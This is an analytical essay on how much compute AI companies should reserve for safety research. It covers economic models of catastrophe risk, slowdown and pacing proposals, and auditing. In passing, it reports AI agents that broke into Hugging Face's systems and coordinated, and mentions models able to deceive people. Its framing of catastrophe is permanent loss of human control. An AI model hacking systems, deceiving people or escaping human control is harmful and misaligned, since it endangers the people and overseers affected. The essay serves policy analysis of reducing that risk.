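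The arithmetic is correct, but the result changes a lot with the assumptions. If danger doubled every ten points, the threshold would be around 240. If a $70 billion disaster were bad enough to act on, the threshold would be about 190. Both disasters are also single events, and the cost of a hack depends on the victim as well as the model's capability. ptd admits that the method is heavily simplified and inaccurate.

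The nuclear comparison is weaker still, because the cost of installing a known safety system is a poor guide to the cost of inventing one. A plant's safety budget pays for things like containment buildings and emergency cooling, which engineers already know how to design and which every new plant needs. An AI company's closest equivalent is monitoring and misuse classifiers. Alignment research is the attempt to learn how to build the equivalent of a containment building for a very capable AI, which nobody yet knows how to do.

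The timing is also odd. The 25% would take effect only when an AI attack could do as much damage as Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident, but nuclear plants had safety systems long before Chernobyl. In the AI Futures Project's model, an AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all white-collar work arrives at about 210 points, only five points after the 25% takes effect. ptd concedes that asking for 25% so late "seems like a bad joke" compared with the AI Futures plans. The argument for the proposal is that companies might agree to it, and that a modest commitment could make a stricter one easier later. This is reasonable, but it would support 20% or 30% just as well.

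### Who gives up the chips

Any extra compute for safety has to be taken from serving customers or from capabilities research. Gan built his economic model to find out which source has the lower economic cost for the same reduction in risk.

The model covers what he calls the takeoff period, from the point where AI can do all of a company's coding to the point where it outperforms top experts. At full speed, with the 50/5/45 split between capabilities research, safety and customers, the period lasts 18 months, and the company's compute doubles every six. The speed of capabilities research rises with the square root of the chips it gets. Halving its share therefore slows it by 29%, but delays the end by only 4.1 months, because the slowed company soon has more chips. (If the share falls from 66% to 15% for the whole period, the same formulas give a delay of about nine months. If speed were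 proportional to chips, the delay would be about twelve, so the AI Futures Project's year is at the high end of what Gan's model allows.)

Safety research builds up knowledge, which reduces all later danger:

knowledge gained per month = 0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%))

danger remaining = e^(−total knowledge)

After a year with 5% of compute going to safety research, total knowledge is 1.03 and 36% of the danger remains. With 14.8%, total knowledge is 1.40 and 25% of the danger remains. Tripling the compute raises knowledge by only about a third because half of the learning doesn't depend on compute. A company also learns from things like watching its deployed models.

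Danger builds up both with each month that a model of a given capability is in use and with each increase in capability. A slowdown gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each increase, but also adds months of exposure along the way.

If customers give up the chips, their service is worse for a while, but new models arrive on time. If capabilities research gives them up, customers keep their share of compute but wait longer for better models and for the compute that the company frees once it no longer needs capabilities research. Which source is better therefore depends on how much of the freed compute can serve customers. If all of it can, customers end up with 95% of the compute, so each month of delay harms them a great deal, and taking the chips from them does less harm. If none of it can, they stay at 45%, delay does little harm, and capabilities research should give up chips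 too. The two sources are equally harmful when customers end up with 63.5%.

Gan then limits customers' losses to 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. The table gives the chance of catastrophe, which he defines as a permanent loss of human control over AI, for several ways of using that allowance. Capabilities research keeps its 50% throughout.

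| Rule | Safety share | Customer share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| One fixed share | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | Over a third, falling to 5% | Under 17% at first, rising to 45% | 51.0% |

Spending early works better because knowledge gained at the start protects against everything that follows, and because customers lose less when the fleet is small and the models are weaker. With this allowance, extending the rule to also cut capabilities research improves the result by less than one point.

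### What produces the 51%

When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the twelve-stage rule lowers it to 14%. In both cases, the rule removes about 49% of the total danger, defined as −ln(1 − probability), so the starting probability makes almost no difference to the percentage removed.

The key number is 0.086, the productivity of safety research, which Gan fitted to a published example rather than measured. In that example, from the AI Futures Project, careful regulation cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan interpreted this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, with safety still getting 5% of compute. For the lower starting point, he assumed that the same pause would cut the chance from 25% to 10%, which is why the two results agree. The model is therefore built on the assumption that one year of ordinary safety research removes nearly two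 thirds of the danger. If safety research were a tenth as productive, a year would remove about 10%.

He also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, that nothing the researchers learn becomes obsolete as models improve, and that a single company follows the rules. He describes the numbers as results of a scenario built from risk judgments, so the 51% is not a forecast.

The answer to where extra safety compute should come from is a little less sensitive to assumptions, though it also changes within plausible ranges. With the 11.5% allowance, capabilities research should give up some compute whenever it would use more than 64% of the total at full speed. According to its accounts, Anthropic put at least 73% of its compute spending toward uses other than serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, so by that measure it should take the extra safety compute from capabilities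 research. A company like OpenAI, which used about half its compute for research in 2025, might lose less by taking it from customers.

The answer also depends on how much customers value their last few chips. Gan assumes that the value of the service grows with the square root of the compute behind it. Short-run estimates of how buyers respond to token prices suggest that the value levels off much faster. In that case, the compute for safety should come from capabilities research, whatever happens to the freed chips. So for the companies that spend the most on research, the model supports the November proposal's choice of where to take the chips, at least if those companies behave as Gan assumes.

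### Amodei's slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei describes pacing in terms of time and gives two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build AI. Second, the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July had worked together in a way that he thinks could cause catastrophic damage if more capable models did the same.

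The September essay proposes three steps, none of which reserves a share of compute for safety. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits with their governments' help, and those governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for alignment. He didn't support a slowdown in 2023, because models then couldn't act as agents or deceive people in any significant way, so there was little to study. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how AI goes wrong.

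In November Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how quickly companies can use new models to build better ones. He suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model for capabilities research. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It applies to each model that advances the frontier, and the company may still use the model for safety research during that time. Alignment researchers would get a short head start with the best available AARs if they had the chips to run them.

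Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He optimistically supposes that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerous levels of capability. A 14-day wait for each generation would total 84 days.

The AI Futures Project judged the 14-day wait more favorably, and Lifland calls it "non-negligible" and useful practice. If every new model had to wait that long throughout the takeoff, the group estimates a median delay of about two weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and about four weeks before it automates nearly all white-collar work. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. Delaying a large training run by six weeks while other research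 continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. The effect is small because of the same software overhang, since researchers keep working during the six weeks.

The proposals are easier to compare in H100-hours of safety research. That total depends on the share of compute a company gives to safety and how long it has before a dangerous model arrives. A four-week delay with the 80,000 H100e that Anthropic apparently devotes to safety would add about 54 million H100-hours. A year's delay with 11% of its fleet devoted to safety would add about 1.9 billion, roughly 36 times as much. The year Amodei hopes for would add 700 million even if the safety share stayed the same. These estimates ignore growth in the fleet.

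Lifland supports most of what Amodei wants the law to require, but would rather cap research compute than block particular models when their safety falls behind. His larger objection is that, even with AIs speeding up the work, researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI. He thinks getting there will take many years of slowdown, which the United States can't manage alone because its lead over China is much shorter. His group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

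### How much compute safety research can use

All these proposals assume that safety researchers could do something useful with more chips or more time. The evidence on chips is indirect and mixed.

OpenAI's Superalignment team got less compute than it asked for, but its 25 or so people would have struggled to use all the compute the company had pledged. Anthropic's two AAR studies used less than 0.5% of the company's safety compute for one week.

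AARs remove the shortage of labor, but they need problems to work on. The 11% share from the November example would be 220,000 H100e of a fleet of 2 million. If AARs used all of it for experiments on small models, at one chip each plus the compute for their thinking, there would be about 190,000 of them. In Anthropic's August study, which covered ten alignment failures, teams of five worked on one failure for up to two days. With teams of that size, the company would need nearly 38,000 alignment failures at once, each with several good benchmarks that a person had checked.

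The same chips would be much easier to use on models close to current products. If each AAR needs 100 H100e, which is a guess, 220,000 H100e would support about 2,200 AARs, or 440 teams. Finding 440 worthwhile questions about large models seems possible, especially if many of them are about whether small-model results hold at full scale. The August proposal's 25% would support about 1,000 teams, which might be too many at first but probably not after a year or two of practice.

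A company could also use compute to reduce risk in ways that don't require thousands of research ideas, though these wouldn't produce much new knowledge. It could train its models with a safer method that needs ten times the compute, which Lifland and colleagues mention as a trade that a risk ceiling would encourage. Or it could monitor its agents more closely.

Safety research could probably use several times its present share of compute well, if much of the increase went to large-scale experiments and the company had time to build up to it. A jump from 4% to 25% in a few weeks would waste a lot of compute. That is a problem for Gan's best rule, which gives safety over a third of all compute on the first day, about seven times its normal share. In his formula, researchers use the new chips immediately and gain about 80% more knowledge each month. If they needed six months to get ready, much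 of the benefit of allocating compute early would disappear.

Gan does test a case in which nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute. Taking chips from capabilities research then sacrifices less than taking them from customers, however much compute customers can use, because slowing that research gives all safety learning more time. A lack of good safety projects is therefore a reason to slow capabilities research rather than give safety a larger share of compute. It is a serious objection to any fixed 25% minimum for safety, but a weak one to the November plan, which sends most of the freed chips to customers.

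### Rivals and relabeled work

A company that caps its capabilities research on its own may fall behind. Dean and Larsen hope audited disclosures would let each company see that the others were keeping their word, so that slowing down would put it at less of a disadvantage. A company could also earn more by selling more compute to customers, at least if it acted alone. In a filing quoted by Gan, Anthropic reports that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply. Going by the same short-run demand estimates, if every company raised the share of its compute sold to customers from about 20% to 50% at the same time, token prices would probably fall almost as fast as sales rose, so total revenue would barely increase.

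China is harder to deal with. Lifland and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to train on and worse methods to steal. This is plausible for companies that depend heavily on copying, but less so for those that can make their own progress. Gan cites an AI Futures Project estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up. The 15% cap is supposed to gain about a year, so a slowdown confined to the United States could use up the whole lead.

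Companies might also relabel capabilities research as something else. The November plan's random sample of non-capabilities projects would be quite good at catching this. Dean and Larsen would choose the projects in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of that compute were going to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time. If the share were a fiftieth, the chance would be 45% per report, and there would be a new report every two weeks. The auditor would still have to recognize the project from its description.

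A company that wanted to cheat would probably do it elsewhere, for instance by renting chips it didn't report. Dean and Larsen worry most about outside compute and misclassified work, and note that either can happen without deliberate lying. They want companies to include the disclosures at first in the safety frameworks they file under California's SB 53, and later in financial reports, where false statements carry real penalties.

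They think extra auditing could keep errors at about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%. By the simple calculation above, this would shorten the delay from about 13 months to about 10, which is a tolerable loss.

Genuine safety research that also improves capabilities may do more harm than cheating. Gan compared 13 versions of how safety research might work and estimated how much higher catastrophe risk would be if a regulator fixed the shares before knowing which version was true. With the 11.5% allowance, the increase was at most 0.15 percentage points when safety work had no effect on capabilities. It was as much as 5.9 points when safety work did affect capabilities and all the freed chips could serve customers. Auditors would need to know how much a method like weak-to-strong supervision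 speeds up development of the next model, and so far even the researchers who develop the method can't say.
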